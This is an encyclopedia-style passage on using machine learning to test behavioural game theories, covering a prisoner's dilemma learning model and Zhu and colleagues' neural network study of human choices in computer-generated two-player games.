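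Researchers have used machine learning to measure how much predictable behaviour these theories still fail to capture. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's simple learning model predicted average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma about as well as the best machine-learning method, which suggests that it left little room for improvement in that case. Existing theories did less well at predicting first choices across a wide range of games. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on these choices predicted people's behaviour better than the leading theories, including level-k models and QRE.

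The predictions of a network of this kind come without an explanation, so Zhu and colleagues modified it until they could interpret it. They inferred that people respond less exactly to payoffs, and reason less well about their opponents, in more complex games. Behavioural theories usually represent these abilities with one or two parameters, such as λ and τ, and keep their values the same for every game in a data set. If the abilities change with the game, a learning model that takes its starting point from such a theory may begin in the wrong place and, in a game with several equilibria, predict the wrong one.
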